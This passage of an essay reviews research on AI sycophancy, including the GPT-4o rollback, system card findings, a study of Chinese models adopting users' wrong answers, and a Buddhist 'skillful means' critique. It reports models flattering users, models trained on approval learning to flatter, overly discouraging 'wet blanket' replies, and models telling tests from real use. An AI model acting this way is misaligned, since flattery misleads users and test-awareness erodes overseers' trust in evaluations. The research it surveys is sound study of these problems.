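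The episode confirms in a real product that approval can pull a model away from what is good for users. It is weaker evidence for the selective flattery that Williams and colleagues found, because OpenAI describes a general shift toward pleasing people. OpenAI also says that memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it has no evidence that this happens broadly. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if 2% of them were as easily swayed as the simulated therapy clients, that would be 10 million people.

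OpenAI's plans after the rollback included giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, much as hindsight training does, and letting users choose among several personalities. Choosing a personality gives people more control, but Hall and Hart's participants were most eager to return to the chatbot that validated them.

### Where models stand in late 2026

Most of the models in Cheng's two papers are now old. The researchers tested models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 between March and August 2025, and developers have worked on the problem since.

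In June 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes its tests of the model. It reported that Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Such replies are also a failure of adaptation. Vimalakīrti's advice on comforting the sick guards against both discouragement and flattery, so a model needs to do more than stop flattering people to follow it.

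The system card also says that the model can largely tell tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on its behavior, but it makes a good test score less reassuring.

Anthropic counts sycophancy among its concerns about users' wellbeing, alongside suicide and self-harm. In July, it found that Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on safety tests that included wellbeing. In September, it reported mixed results for Claude Mythos 5.1 compared with Mythos 5 on a similar set. Both sets of tests also cover topics such as harmful requests and bias, so they show little about flattery. Still, the results suggest that newer models don't automatically treat users better.

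Independent tests are less encouraging. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao on 12,165 yes-or-no questions, with and without a user's mistaken opinion. Each model ran with its reasoning mode on and off. The mistaken opinion lowered accuracy in five of the six settings, by at most 5.2 percentage points.

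Individual answers changed much more than that modest average suggests. With reasoning off, DeepSeek switched to the user's wrong answer on 12.1% of the questions it had first answered correctly, and to "uncertain" on another 18.4%. Since overall accuracy fell so little, many other answers must have become correct. Reasoning made all three models less likely to switch from a correct answer to "uncertain". But when a model was initially uncertain, reasoning made it more likely to adopt the user's mistake, and Qwen did so in 56.1% of such cases. Reasoning at length may lead a model that had no view to find a justification for the user's.

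Telling the models to judge independently raised Qwen's accuracy by up to 7.2 points but did not improve DeepSeek's or Doubao's. In some cases the instruction turned correct answers into uncertain ones. Lee describes a more hopeful result from a Georgia Tech simulation, where an instruction not to simply agree cut replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%. How well such instructions work evidently depends on the model and the task.

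Sycophancy scores also depend on how researchers access the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares answers from chat products with those the same models give through the programmers' interface, using *ELEPHANT*'s measures on 1,000 forum posts and 1,000 pairs of opposing accounts. Most people use the chat product, so a score from the programmers' interface may not describe the advice they get.

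### When tailored advice helps

These results don't imply that models should answer everyone alike. Hall and Hart's challenging chatbot also responded to each person's relationship problem, and the people who used it thought harder about that problem. They could be mistaken in feeling that they learned more, but their longer and fuller answers are evidence of effort. In the RLHS study, too, people met their goals more often with a model trained on ratings given in hindsight.

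Cheng and colleagues cite another encouraging case, a 2024 study in which Costello, Pennycook and Rand durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories through dialogues with AI. A dialogue can respond to the particular reasons someone gives, which a leaflet cannot. This is close to skillful means, although the goal is more accurate belief rather than awakening. The study also shows that a conversation can change someone's mind in a direction they did not initially want.

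Someone could use the same persuasive power for a worse purpose, so persuading people is not by itself evidence of helping them. Here the benefit is fairly clear, because researchers can check a conspiracy theory's claims.

Sycophancy is harder to measure. Batzner and colleagues identified five common methods: giving the model a persona for the user, asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, putting misleading words in the question, showing an image with a false description, and having another model grade the replies. None of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive the sycophantic behavior. Batzner and colleagues recommend that researchers either ask people about this or use a more modest term, such as "agreeableness bias".

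A grader can mistake kindness for flattery, and *ELEPHANT*'s figures for validation probably include some of these mistakes. But asking users would not settle whether a reply was kind or flattering, because the people in Cheng's experiments called the model objective whether it agreed with them or not. Users can say whether a reply felt condescending or insincere, but finding out whether it did them good requires a different measurement, such as whether they later spoke to the person they had quarreled with and were glad they did.

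### Whether insight would have made a difference

Experiments by Cheng and colleagues show that agreeable replies change people's judgments. They don't show that training a model on approval produces such replies, because the researchers either selected the replies or instructed a model to give them. The evidence for that comes from work like that of Williams and colleagues, and from the GPT-4o update. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter in *Science*, therefore goes too far when it credits Cheng and colleagues with establishing a causal link between how developers align models and how people then behave.

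A lack of wisdom can't explain why people who talked to one of the two chatbots in Cheng's live chats became less willing to apologize, even if a Mahāyāna critic could see all of this as means without wisdom. Both chatbots were GPT-4o with different instructions, so any insight one lacked, the other lacked too. The model that Williams and colleagues trained had no more claim to realization before training than after it, yet it gave mostly sound advice at the start. Its conduct changed when the researchers changed what they rewarded.

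The critic can answer that insight matters most when rewards change. On this view, a realized teacher would keep telling students the truth even if they began to reward flattery, whereas this model adapted to the new rewards within a few rounds. The model did adapt, but the experiments included no advisor with insight, so they can't show that one would have stayed truthful. OpenAI's account also suggests a safeguard that doesn't require realization, since another reward signal had limited GPT-4o's flattery until the update weakened that signal. To test the critic's claim, researchers would have to give the same incentives to two advisors who differ only in insight, but nobody yet knows how to verify that difference.
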